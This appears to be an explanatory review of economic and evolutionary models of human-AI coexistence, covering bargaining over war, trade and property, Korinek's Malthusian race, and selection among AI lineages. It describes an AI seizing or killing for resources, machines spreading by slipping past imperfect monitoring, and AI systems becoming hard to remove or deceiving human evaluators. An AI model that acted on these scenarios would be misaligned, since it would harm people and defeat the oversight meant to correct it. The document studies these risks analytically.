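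The prize in their model also stays at 5,000 however rich the two sides become. If an attacker could seize everything the other side had earned, the prize would grow with every trade. At a discount factor of 0.9999 per trade, future trade is worth 30,000, and the prize would exceed that after about 8,300 trades.

Even when trade is worth more than an attack, mutual attack remains a Nash equilibrium. A side that trades peacefully risks getting nothing if the other attacks, so it needs some confidence that the other will not. That confidence must be at least 91 per cent if peaceful trade is worth 5,100 to each side, 50 per cent if it is worth 6,000, and 10 per cent if it is worth 14,000.

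Salib and Goldstein say that risk dominance, a standard test for which equilibrium is safer to play, favours trade, but with their payoffs this is true only if trade is worth more than 6,000. They accept that coordination is harder when the payoffs are close, and see legal rights as a way for humans to show that they expect to gain more from trade than from conflict.

They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace between people. In one randomised experiment, Israelis who were given a chance to invest in Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side expected the other to become far more capable within a few years, and such a rapid change is the main danger in the commitment problem.

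### Would legal rights speed up the shift in power?

AI systems with property could buy more computing power, political influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger and suggest that AI systems keep their rights only if they don't use their wealth to become more able to harm humans. They also argue that trade avoids the problem of shifting power, because it creates new value instead of moving a fixed amount between the sides.

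To test this argument with the earlier example, suppose D is 0.05 without rights, so humans don't attack. Now suppose rights allow trade worth an extra 0.2 per period to humans but also raise D to 0.10. If the stronger AI side later leaves humans with only what they could expect from war, they keep the extra 0.2 for just one period. Waiting is then worth at most 1.2 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.8, which is less than the 5 they expect from attacking, so granting the rights leads humans to attack.

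If humans could keep the extra 0.2 in every period, waiting would be worth up to 6.6, and there would be no war. So trade prevents conflict only if humans can keep their share of the value it creates once the AI side is stronger. This requires the same kind of promise that was missing before.

Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI system with no need of humans and nothing to fear from them would have no reason to cooperate. They think only an extremely powerful system could reach that point, because it would need to defeat humans with few losses and almost no risk, before humans could destroy the resources it wanted. Cooperation also requires that human labour or property remain worth paying for, since otherwise the AI would gain more by seizing resources than by trading.

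The more a war would destroy, the more humans could get in a deal to avoid it. If humans have a 2 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy 2 per cent of the resource, they would get between 2 and 4 per cent in a deal. If war would destroy 30 per cent because the losing humans wrecked what they could, they could get as much as 31 per cent. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", an automatic system that would destroy resources after an AI takeover. It would make the threat of destruction more believable, but it could also go off by mistake.

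AI systems might find other ways to make their promises believable. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests that advanced AI systems could make commitments to each other that humans cannot make. Such a commitment would protect people only if they could check it and the AI side could not undo it after becoming stronger.

### Hawks, doves and waiting

Biologists use simpler games for animals that fight over food or territory without negotiating. *Serious Games* applies two of them to humans and AI.

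In the Hawk-Dove game, a hawk fights for a resource and a dove gives way to a hawk. Suppose the resource adds 10 to an animal's payoff and losing a fight subtracts 40. When two hawks meet, each wins half the time, so each gets an average of (10 − 40)/2 = −15. A hawk that meets a dove gets 10 and the dove gets 0, while two doves get 5 each. In a single population, the two strategies do equally well when the fraction of hawks is 10/40, or a quarter, which is the value of the resource divided by the amount subtracted for losing a fight.

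*Serious Games* concludes that a similar mixture of aggression and restraint will probably emerge between humans and AI, but this doesn't follow if they are two separate populations. Suppose a quarter of each population starts as hawks, and the AI population then becomes slightly more aggressive. Humans now do better as doves, and as more of them become doves, aggression becomes more rewarding for the AI population. This feedback makes the mixture unstable and moves the contest towards one side always fighting and the other always giving way.

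In the war of attrition, suppose the resource is worth 10 to each side, and humans lose 2 and the AI side loses 1 for each month they wait, until one of them withdraws. In one equilibrium, each side gives up at random, at a rate that makes the other indifferent between staying and leaving. Humans lose 2 a month waiting for a prize of 10, so the AI side must give up at a rate of 20 per cent a month. The AI side loses only 1 a month, so humans must give up at a rate of 10 per cent a month.

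The AI side therefore gives up first two times out of three, although it loses less per unit of time spent waiting. On average, the two sides together lose 10 by waiting, which is the full value of the prize. In other equilibria, one side gives up immediately. *Serious Games* mentions sharing conventions, limits on how long contests last and unequal outcomes as possible results, but doesn't establish which to expect.

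The current version of *Serious Games* adds a computer simulation of people working with chatbots on health policy and regulation. The researchers set each human trait mainly by counting how many of eight earlier papers mentioned it, so rationality scores seven out of eight. They based the AI traits on published work, benchmark results and their own assumptions. They gave Anthropic's Claude a relatively high value for cooperation, and the simulation with Claude ended in cooperation.

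The simulation shows how such games could run on a computer, but it doesn't measure what either side would gain or lose in a real contest. The number of papers that mention rationality is weak evidence of how people would behave in a dispute over electricity. A chatbot's role in health policy doesn't give it an independent claim on a power supply. Without estimates of the value of the resource and the losses from fighting, neither game can predict whether humans and AI would share it.

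## Would trade and property leave humans with enough?

If humans and AI respect each other's property, neither has to fight or threaten. Each buys what it wants, and prices determine how much of a shared resource each side gets. Humans can still lose most of the resource, because a buyer with more money can outbid them without breaking any law.

### Competition through prices

Suppose a year's supply of energy is 100 units, humans need 20 of them, and humans and AIs both spend all their income on energy. The price per unit settles at their total income divided by 100, where they can just afford the whole supply, so each side's share of the energy equals its share of income.

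| | Before AI growth | After AI growth |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Human share of income | 30% | 15% |
| Human income | 300 | 1,500 |
| Price of a unit of energy | 10 | 100 |
| Energy humans can buy | 30 | 15 |

Human income rises fivefold, but the price of energy rises tenfold, so people end up 5 units short. With 15 per cent of total income, they get 15 units of energy whether the total is 10,000 or 10 million. They could still gain in other ways by spending some of their money on things that need little energy, such as software, but software can't replace the energy needed to heat a house.

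This result holds as long as humans and AI spend the same fraction of their incomes on energy, even if they don't spend everything on it. If AI spent half its income on energy and humans spent all of theirs, the humans' 15 per cent share of total income would buy 26 units.

Ownership matters because the money spent on energy becomes somebody's income. Suppose a fifth of that money goes to the owners of the energy sites, and the rest pays for the work of producing the energy. Humans do an eighth of that work by value, which earns them enough to buy 10 units of energy. AI does the other seven-eighths and earns enough to buy 70 units, of which it needs 50 to keep running.

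| What humans own | Units from work | Units from ownership | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sites | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A quarter of the sites | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| All the sites | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| All the sites and the AI systems | 10 | 40 | 50 |

If human work then became worthless, people who owned all the sites but no AI would have exactly the 20 units they need. Those who owned a quarter of the sites would have 5 units.

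These totals can hide large differences between people. If a tenth of the population owned every site, humans as a whole would still have 30 units. But the other nine-tenths would have only about 9 units from their work, half of the 18 they need.

### Korinek's Malthusian race

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats both humans and machines as entities that absorb scarce resources, contribute work and grow or shrink in number, whereas economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as tools. He writes in the Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* that "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity".

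His model has two main equations. The first applies separately to humans (h) and machines (m), and the second gives total output:

next period's L = G(x) × L

Y = F(L_h, L_m, T)

L is the amount of labour each side supplies, and x is the output each unit of labour absorbs. The function G gives the growth factor for each x. T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Humans and machines together absorb all of the output, Y. When x is at the subsistence level s, G equals 1 and numbers stay constant. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that human populations tend towards such a level.

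In Korinek's simplest example, human and machine labour can replace each other:

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

A_h and A_m measure how productive a unit of each kind is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that α is 0.5, T and A_h are 1, and a unit of either kind needs 0.1 to subsist. Output is then the square root of total effective labour, and without machines the economy supports 100 people.

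Korinek shows that adding machines to a human economy raises the number of people it can support only if (1 − α)A_m/s_m exceeds A_h/s_h. Here that means a machine must be more than twice as productive as a person. A less productive machine would add less than its own upkeep.

Now suppose a machine is four times as productive as a person. The steady state depends on who owns T, because its owners collect half of all output as rent.

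| Share of T that humans own | Humans | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 133 | 67 | 20 |
| 50% | 93 | 218 | 31 |
| 10% | 22 | 361 | 38 |
| 0% | 0 | 400 | 40 |

In the first row, a person earns 0.025 from work, a quarter of what they need, and gets the other three-quarters from rent. Machines earn just enough to cover their upkeep. Korinek writes that one could describe this as humans owning the machines, or as the machines being free "but broke". Output is highest in the last row, where there are no people. Korinek argues that an economy doesn't need human customers, because machines can produce for one another.

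What Korinek calls a Malthusian race begins when machines keep getting more productive. He concludes that human wages and human numbers both tend to zero unless one of three conditions holds:

- Machines have no property rights, so humans collect all the rent.
- The things people consume don't require any fixed resource that machines value.
- Machines cannot do without something that only human labour can make.

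The first condition seems stricter than necessary, because humans disappear from the example only if they lose their stake in T. If they keep a tenth of T while machines become ten times more productive, wages fall, but rents rise with output, and the number of people the economy supports grows from 22 to 193.

Humans might gradually lose their property. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) suggests that machines could accumulate resources by being more productive or more patient, as well as by force. If people sold 2 per cent of their remaining holdings each year, they would have half left after 34 years and a tenth after 114. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) compares humans with horses, which worked on farms for centuries until tractors replaced them. The comparison leaves out ownership, because the horses had no land to live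 off when their work lost its value.

### Wages when a resource cannot be reproduced

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine how wages change as machines take over tasks one at a time, starting with the simplest. Production needs every task, so cheap automated tasks at first make the remaining human ones more valuable. Wages then depend on whether automation makes labour less scarce faster than the accumulation of machines and other capital makes it scarcer. If enough difficult tasks always remain, wages can rise forever.

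This possibility disappears when they add a factor M that nobody can make more of, such as minerals or land. Once automation has gone far enough, output in their model is

Y = A × (K + L)^α × M^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour and A is now the general level of technology. Labour and capital have become interchangeable, so a unit of labour earns only what a unit of capital earns.

The fixed factor makes this outcome unavoidable because it limits how much capital is worth building. If α is 0.9, doubling both capital and labour while M stays the same raises output by 87 per cent instead of 100. Investors eventually stop adding capital, while automation continues. Korinek and Suh prove that if the share of tasks automated approaches 100 per cent in the long run, wages fall to the return on capital in finite time, even if some tasks always remain for people. They also simulate an economy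 with α at 0.9 in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Wages there peak after about 10 years and reach the return on capital after 25.

If capital then amounts to 99 times the supply of labour, workers get 0.9 per cent of output, the owners of M get 10 per cent, and the owners of capital get the rest. A single human household supplies both the labour and the capital in the model, so the workers' small share doesn't predict human poverty. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, likewise says that cheap substitutes could push wages below subsistence while people who own capital become very rich.

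### Machines that make machines

Ownership helps people only if the economy still makes something they want to buy. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy that might stop making such things, even though people own all the firms and all the electricity.

Each firm in the model runs one machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The machine's software controls what it makes. The machine first builds a set number of new machines, each with a copy of its code, and then uses its remaining capacity to make goods for people. Firms can switch machines off but cannot change the code.

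For example, let total output be 4 × machines × electricity/(machines + electricity), with 100 units of electricity. People get the most consumer goods when there are 100 machines. Each machine then produces 2 units of output, its own replacement and one consumer good. Suppose a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself and 0.9 consumer goods. If firms give it as much electricity as any other machine, its descendants multiply by 1.1 in every round. They grow from one machine in a million to one in a thousand in about 72 rounds.

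Ely and Szentes look for market equilibria, meaning prices at which firms make no profit and supply equals demand. They then test whether an equilibrium is stable when a few machines with slightly altered code appear. Stability depends on how well buyers can tell machines apart.

Under perfect transparency, buyers know every machine's code, and each type has its own price. In the example, ordinary machines and units of electricity each sell for 1. Suppose altered machines that make too many copies sell for nothing. A firm that runs one would pay 1 for electricity and get goods worth only 0.9, so it leaves the machine unplugged. The efficient equilibrium is then stable. But Ely and Szentes prove only that prices like these are possible. If the altered machines also sold for 1, firms would run them as usual and the machines would spread.

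If buyers know nothing about the code, all machines sell for the same price. The efficient equilibrium still exists, but any machine that makes extra copies can invade it. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make nothing but machines. The example then has 300 machines, each getting a third of a unit of electricity and producing only its own replacement. Total output has risen from 200 to 300, but people get none of it. The price of electricity has fallen to zero, so owning it earns nothing. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes this as a failure of the first welfare theorem, the standard result that competitive markets leave no way to make one person better off without making another worse off.

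Ely and Szentes think the most realistic case is imperfect monitoring, where buyers see a noisy measure of how many copies a machine has made. Suppose the error is never more than 10 per cent of the normal number of copies, with small errors more likely than large ones (a triangular distribution), and buyers scrap every machine whose maker's reading is above the normal range. A machine that makes 10 per cent too many copies gets such a reading half the time, so its line multiplies by only 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 per round and dies out. A machine that makes 1 per cent too many gets one only 0.5 per cent of the time, so its line multiplies by about 1.005 per round and spreads.

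They conclude that "even the slightest departure from perfect transparency" leaves the machine-only economy as the only stable outcome. However precise the monitoring is, some alteration is small enough to go undetected, and another can then follow from the new starting point.

The result doesn't specify how long this takes. In the example, a thousandfold increase in the share of altered machines takes about 1,400 rounds. If monitoring were ten times as precise, the same increase would take about 138,000 rounds for the fastest-spreading alteration.

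The proof also requires the largest measurement errors to be vanishingly rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine making 1 per cent too many copies would be caught 5 per cent of the time. Its line would multiply by 1.01 × 0.95 = 0.96 and die out, as would any line whose machines made even more copies. Strict buyers could then protect the efficient economy without perfect transparency.

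It matters even more that nobody in the model can correct the software. A real company that found its factories making fewer and fewer consumer goods could restore an old version of the code. The danger would return if companies couldn't tell which version was sound, or if machines' main customers were other machines and no company had a reason to check.

### An AI that can take instead of trade

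The models so far assume that nobody steals. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* drops that assumption. It responds to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had complained that people worried about AI had no formal models.

The essay starts from a textbook market without production. Each consumer owns some of every good, can trade at market prices and always wants more of everything. One consumer is a superintelligent AI system that can kill all the others and take their goods before trade begins. The essay calls the result a Walrasian existential risk equilibrium, after the economist Léon Walras.

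Its theorem is that an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone always exists, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI. The proof has three steps:

1. If the AI kills the others, it owns every good. Set the prices in proportion to how much it values a little more of each good when it holds the whole supply. At these prices it can't improve its position by swapping one good for another.
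2. The AI therefore wants exactly what exists, so the market clears. This is an equilibrium.
3. If the AI spares the others, it can't end up with more of any good than the whole supply. It is therefore no better off than if it had killed them.

The essay allows for a tie if the AI already gets everything it wants by trading. Its own assumptions rule this out, because the other consumers own goods too and will keep or buy something the AI wants. Every equilibrium in the model therefore involves killing.

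This result assumes that seizure wastes no resources and always succeeds. In the energy example, trade might give the AI 70 units and humans 30, while seizure would give the AI all 100. But with risk and damage like those in the bargaining model, say an 80 per cent chance of success and a fifth of the energy destroyed, seizure would give the AI only 64 units on average, and it would do better to trade.

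If humans had only 15 units, the AI would get 85 by trading and would have even less reason to attack, so in this calculation people's property is safest when they have little of it.

The essay concedes that the model doesn't show whether an AI could kill everyone. Its purpose is to make sceptics say which assumption they reject. They might argue that AI systems won't have the means to kill everyone, or that developers will give them goals that rule out killing.

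Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, go further and leave out the market altogether. After an AI takeover in their model, one system decides how to use all output. If it has no interest in people, it maximises its own kind of consumption, C†, and capital K changes according to

change in K = Y − C† − δK

where δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Human consumption appears nowhere in this equation, so people get nothing and die immediately. In another version, the system values only some of the things people need. It provides those, stops providing the rest (which could include fresh water or oxygen), and people die anyway.

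In these cases, the objective and the assumption of total control already determine how humans and AI divide resources, so the division is not a finding. Growiec and Prettner use the cases mainly to calculate how much extinction risk would be worth accepting in return for faster growth.

### Comparative advantage and secure property

A reader's comment on the Walrasian essay points out that people also produce things, so an AI might gain more by keeping them alive. The argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The principle is usually credited to the economist David Ricardo.

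Suppose an AI system can produce 10 designs or 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce a tenth of a design or 1 repair. The AI gives up a whole design for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of one. If the AI instead trades the person half a design for each repair, it gives up half as much per repair, and the person gets half a design for an hour's work instead of a tenth.

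Comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade but not an adequate income. The AI will never give more than one design for a repair, because it can do the repair itself by giving up one design. If it becomes ten times faster at repairs but no faster at designs, the most it will give falls to a tenth of a design. The person then gains nothing from trading, even if a tenth of a design is enough to live on.

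The principle also doesn't protect people from an AI that could take their resources. Suppose people use 20 units of energy and supply goods that the AI could make for itself with 5. Ignoring the risks of an attack, the AI would gain 15 units by removing them. If the AI needed 30 units to make the same goods, it would lose 10 by removing them. Trade therefore protects people from such an AI only while they can supply something it wants using less of the shared resource than it would need.

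Law could preserve demand for human work. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as those of judges and priests, that a society reserves for people even when machines could do them. In their model without a fixed factor, enough of these jobs can keep wages growing. But they doubt that these jobs would always stay reserved for people. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, keeping human judges could become hard to justify.

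Secure property gives people stronger protection than trade alone. Someone who owns enough energy to live on, and the means to use it, can refuse any trade that would leave them worse off, even if their work is worth nothing to AI. For this to protect most people, they must own enough and keep it, and courts and governments must continue to enforce their claims after AI systems control most of the wealth.

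Korinek proposes steering technological progress, along with two policies that would help people keep access to the resource. One of those two is a regular subsistence income, which would have to rise with the resource's price. In the energy example, a fixed payment of 200 a year buys the 20 units people need when the price is 10 per unit, but only 2 units when it is 100.

His other policy is a human "reservation", in which people hold restricted rights to land or energy. If the restriction is a ban on selling those rights to AI, people cannot trade them away at any price, even when a sale might leave some of them better off.

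## Would natural selection among AI systems favour those that benefit humans?

In Ely and Szentes's model economy, machines stopped making goods for people because machines whose code made extra copies became more common. No machine or firm intended this. The same could happen among AI systems wherever some kinds spread faster than others. Whether those kinds would benefit people depends on what makes a system spread, which so far people largely decide.

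### Behaviour that looks planned

Suppose one AI system in a hundred is hard to remove because its owner's daily operations depend on it. At each round of upgrades, companies retire 10 per cent of the hard-to-remove systems and 20 per cent of the others, and replace each one with a copy of a system still in use. The ratio of hard-to-remove systems to others rises by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, in every round. After 39 rounds, about half of all systems are hard to remove. The mix changes without any individual system changing or planning anything, though an observer could wrongly conclude that AI systems had learned to protect themselves.

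*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a similar case in nature. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, infects an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish because it spreads the parasite's genetic information at the ant's expense. He uses the word in the same sense for AI systems, without implying anything about their intentions.

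Natural selection needs three conditions, which Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Things without genes can meet these conditions, as web browsers do. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft built its next browser on the technology behind Chrome. AI systems also meet the conditions, since companies use many different systems, develop new ones from old ones and imitate whatever succeeds.

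Hendrycks argues that selection may come to shape AI more than its designers do, because competing companies and armed forces will adopt the most effective systems and give up oversight that slows them down. He also argues that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. For example, an AI system with the rule "don't get caught" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so it will generally perform better. If both claims are right, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Even if some developers built AI that cares about people, their competitors' systems would displace it. Hendrycks allows that worldwide coordination could prevent this by restraining competition.

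As long as people choose which AI systems to copy, a system can spread by helping them. Hendrycks says a system could become more common by being useful, but also by merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off or seeking power. He doesn't calculate how these advantages compare, so his argument explains how selfish systems could win but not how likely that is.

### Programs that design their successors

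Harris (2026) treats the question more mathematically in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. (He is not the Harris of the grid experiments described earlier.) Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI program might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore places all possible programs on an infinite tree, where branches lead from each program to the successors it might design, each with its own probability. Evolution moves outwards along the branches and never returns to an earlier program.

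In this model, humans allocate computing power, and a program's fitness is the amount they give to its descendants. Humans can favour one program over another, but they don't control which successors a program proposes.

A program's immediate fitness can be a poor guide to its long-run success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A has 3 descendants in every later generation. B has 1, then 2, then 4, so its lineage is larger from the third generation on. Harris measures long-run success by the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation. It is 1 for A and 2 for B.

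Harris proves that fitness need not rise. If each program designs only one successor, slightly worse than itself, the whole population gets steadily worse, because humans can only divide computing among the available programs. The biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises assumes a population without mutation, and programs that redesign their successors are very far from that condition.

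The result changes under two further assumptions: fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which can only copy itself. Locked copies preserve each improvement, and the best of them gradually crowd out everything else. Harris proves that almost the whole population then ends up close to the highest fitness that any program on the tree can reach. If fitness has no upper limit, programs of very low fitness can keep reappearing in large numbers even with locking.

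A program's high fitness benefits people only if people allocate computing for the right reasons. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of two independently evolving parts: real capability and success at deceiving human evaluators. With locking and an upper limit, selection drives both parts to their maximum. An honest program loses to an equally capable one that also deceives. If capability can add up to 10 and deception up to 3, the population's fitness ends up near 13, with about 3 of that coming from deception.

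To reduce this danger, Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. Programs might still evolve to exploit flaws in the tasks, but they would gain nothing by fooling people. He also points out that high fitness across almost the whole population does not ensure safety if a single badly misaligned program can cause a catastrophe.

Harris leaves out communication between AI systems, strategy, and any change in how AI and people respond to each other. The main limitation for studying coexistence is that people appear only as the source of fitness. Their number never changes, so the model cannot be used to study AI systems that harm the people who allocate the computing.

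### Alignment as insurance

Lo and Zhao add a human population that AI behaviour can help or harm. In each generation, an AI instance either spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, such as public-health work, or spends everything on its own replication. The aligned share f is the probability that an instance provides the service, and all instances of a lineage inherit the same f. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment and lasts between three months and a year, so one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

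Lo and Zhao argue that selection could favour AI lineages that help people, even though helping slows their growth. Instances of a lineage share model weights and infrastructure, so a single fault, power shortage or shutdown can stop all of them at once, and they may need people to restore them. If people prefer to restore the instances that helped them, alignment works like insurance. It reduces growth a little in every normal generation but makes restoration more likely after a failure.

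Lo and Zhao compare lineages over many generations by the average logarithm of the growth factor, because growth compounds. Suppose a lineage grows by 50 per cent in half of its generations and shrinks by 40 per cent in the other half. Its average growth is 5 per cent per generation, but it shrinks by a tenth over each pair of good and bad generations, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The average logarithm is negative, which reflects this decline. In the long run, selection favours the aligned share with the highest average logarithm.

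A failure happens with probability p in each AI generation. People then restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, where s ranges from 0.5 (randomly targeted help) to 1 (perfectly targeted help). Each instance they restore adds h_H instances to the next generation. The lineage can also restore itself, which adds h_A for every instance, whether aligned or self-directed.

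With r = 2s − 1, the difference between the two probabilities, a lineage's growth factors are:

normal generation: m × (1 − cf)

generation with a failure: (1 − s)h_H + h_A + f × r × h_H

Here m is the growth factor of a lineage that never helps. The average logarithm is then

p × log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H] + (1 − p) × log[m(1 − cf)]

At the best f, a slightly larger aligned share would add as much to the first term as it takes from the second:

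p × r h_H/[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H] = (1 − p) × c/(1 − cf)

Solving this for f gives the share that selection favours:

favoured share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

If the result is negative, the favoured share is 0, and if it is above 1, the favoured share is 1. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises with the risk of failure and falls with the resources that alignment uses up. The second term lowers the share to account for help that people mistakenly give to self-directed instances, and the third lowers it to account for the lineage's ability to restore itself. The growth factor m no longer appears, so the favoured share does not depend on how fast AI multiplies in normal times.

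Suppose failures happen in 2 per cent of generations (p = 0.02) and alignment uses 5 per cent of an instance's resources (c = 0.05).

| Targeting accuracy s | Self-restoration relative to human restoration, h_A/h_H | Favoured aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.41 or more | 0 |

In the first row, a lineage that never helps people dies out at the first failure, while one that always helps recovers fully from each failure but loses 5 per cent of its growth in every normal generation. A lineage with a share of 0.40 recovers less well but grows faster between failures. After 50 AI generations, it is typically about 1.8 times as large as a lineage that always helps and started at the same size.

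The other rows show how easily the incentive disappears. With perfect targeting, selection no longer favours any alignment once a lineage can do about 41 per cent as much to restore itself as people can. Even if a lineage cannot restore itself at all, people have to choose correctly more than about 77.5 per cent of the time for selection to favour alignment.

If people restore AI instances at random, selection never favours alignment, however much AI depends on people. Suppose one lineage runs hospitals, and the healthier workforce repairs data centres faster. Every lineage benefits from the repairs, but only the one running the hospitals has given up resources. Butler's conjecture that machines will be kind while they depend on people therefore also requires that people can tell the kind machines from the others and treat them better.

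People can also reward aligned instances in normal generations, for example with data or hardware. If the reward is a fraction B of a self-directed instance's normal output, and people hand it out with the same accuracy s, Lo and Zhao prove that selection favours full alignment when rB is at least c. At s = 0.9 and c = 0.05, a reward of 6.25 per cent is enough. This holds however rare failures are and however well AI can restore itself, so steady rewards give a much stronger incentive than rescue after a failure. However, the total reward needed would rise with the number of AI instances, and Lo and Zhao don't examine whether people could keep supplying it.

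### How the insurance loses its value

A lineage could invest in its own backup systems instead of helping people. Each unit of resources spent on alignment brings rh_H/c units of extra restoration after a failure, which is 16 units with s = 0.9, c = 0.05 and h_H = 1. Selection favours spending only on alignment if a unit spent on backups brings less than 16, and only on backups if it brings more. At the switch, the lineage still spends about 1.4 per cent of its output on protection against failures, but none of it goes to people any more. A small improvement in backup technology can therefore reduce the favoured share from 0.28 to zero.

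Alignment can disappear even if technology doesn't improve, because a growing AI population has to share the help people can give. Suppose people can provide 1,000 units of restoration after each failure and target it perfectly, and each AI instance can restore 0.1 units by itself.

| AI instances | Human restoration per instance | h_A/h_H | Favoured aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
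| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 4,100 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0 |

Lo and Zhao call this dilution. They prove that it eventually ends alignment permanently if AI can keep growing without human help. In this example, that requires the number of self-directed instances to grow by only a little under 5 per cent in a normal generation. If AI can't keep growing without help, failures keep cutting its population back, and alignment may return when the population is small. Dilution also depends on the kind of help. An engineer can repair only one data centre at a time, but a software patch can serve any number of instances.

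Humans may also stop checking which instances deserve help. Checking takes effort, and those who don't check may still benefit from aligned AI. Lo and Zhao divide humans into those who check and those who restore instances at random, and assume that children inherit their parents' habit. If both groups benefit equally, those who don't check grow in number faster because they avoid the effort. Checking then dies out, s falls towards 0.5, and selection no longer favours alignment.

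The outcome can differ if people who check keep some of the benefit for themselves. Suppose they always choose correctly, AI can't restore itself, and p and c are as before. Selection then favours some alignment only if more than about 55 per cent of people check. Suppose also that the private benefit of checking adds 0.1 times the aligned share to a person's growth rate, and the effort subtracts 0.02. Checking then has a net private benefit only if the aligned share is above 0.20, which requires 71 per cent of people to check. Checking spreads to everyone above that level and disappears below it. As AI becomes more abundant, the private benefit increases and the critical level falls, but checking may die out before this helps.

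People can change such habits within a year, so it is odd to treat this as natural selection among them. A government can also pay inspectors out of taxes, so that every citizen shares the expense. The free-rider problem could be more serious between countries or companies, since each would prefer the others to do the inspecting.

### How much alignment people need

Even if selection favours some alignment, it may not favour enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows per generation at the rate

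g + E × [f × b − (1 − f) × d]

Here g is the growth rate without AI, b is the benefit of aligned activity and d is the damage from self-directed activity. E measures how strongly AI affects people. It is zero without AI and rises towards a maximum, E_max, as the number of AI instances per person increases.

To find the aligned share that people need, set growth to zero at the maximum influence:

g + E_max × [f × b − (1 − f) × d] = 0

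Collecting the terms with f gives f × (b + d) = d − g/E_max, so

required share = (d − g/E_max)/(b + d)

With the invented values g = 0.1, b = 1, d = 0.5 and E_max = 1, the required share is 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27. In the dilution example, the favoured share is 0.30 with 1,000 AI instances. If the share stayed there, the human population would grow by about 5 per cent per generation at the maximum influence. With 2,000 instances the favoured share is 0.20, and the human population would shrink by about 9 per cent. Selection favours too little alignment to sustain the human population once there are more than about 1,360 AI instances, well below the roughly 4,100 at which it stops favouring any alignment.

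Failures, resources and restoration determine how fast AI lineages grow, and therefore the favoured share. The required share depends instead on how AI affects people, so the favoured share can fall below it. If self-directed activity did twice as much damage, the required share would rise to 0.45, while the favoured share would stay the same. Restoration alone could then never support enough alignment in this example, since even perfect targeting and no self-restoration give a favoured share of only 0.40.

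Lo and Zhao prove that both populations grow without limit if the favoured share stays above the required one, and that the human population falls to zero if it stays below. Both results require that AI can outgrow people without human help, which is an easy condition to meet when AI generations are short. If people grow by 10 per cent per generation and AI goes through 50 generations in that time, AI has to grow by only about 0.2 per cent in each. Under this condition, both dilution and a complete loss of checking lead to human extinction in the model, provided the required share is above zero.

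The decline may take a long time to appear. With an aligned share of 0.20, the human population in the example keeps growing until the influence of AI reaches about half its maximum. A growing human population therefore doesn't prove that AI is aligned enough to prevent a later decline.

In the cases so far, the human capacity to restore AI has not depended on the size of the human population. Lo and Zhao also consider a capacity that grows with the human population and, like the software patch, is not diluted by a larger AI population. More people can then do more to restore AI, which raises the favoured share and helps the human population grow further. A smaller population can do less, so the favoured share falls and the population shrinks further.

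Two of the simulations start from identical populations, with a required share of 0.32, and differ only in when failures happen. In one, five failures during the first human generation slow AI down. The favoured share rises above 0.32 by the fourth human generation, and the human population keeps growing. In the other, only one failure occurs in that time, so AI becomes abundant before alignment has risen far enough, and the human population declines towards zero. In 52 per cent of 1,000 such simulations, the favoured share passed the required share within ten human generations. Failures of AI systems can therefore help people in this model by giving alignment time to increase.

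### Protection through full dependence

The result is different if AI can't restore itself at all. If self-directed AI harms people and the human population falls, people can do less to restore AI, so each failure reduces the AI population more. AI's influence on people then weakens, and they recover. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population then can't decline to zero, even if AI is less aligned than people need. In their simulation of this case, the favoured share is 0.20, below the required share of 0.32. The human population declines, AI collapses, people recover, and AI starts to grow again.

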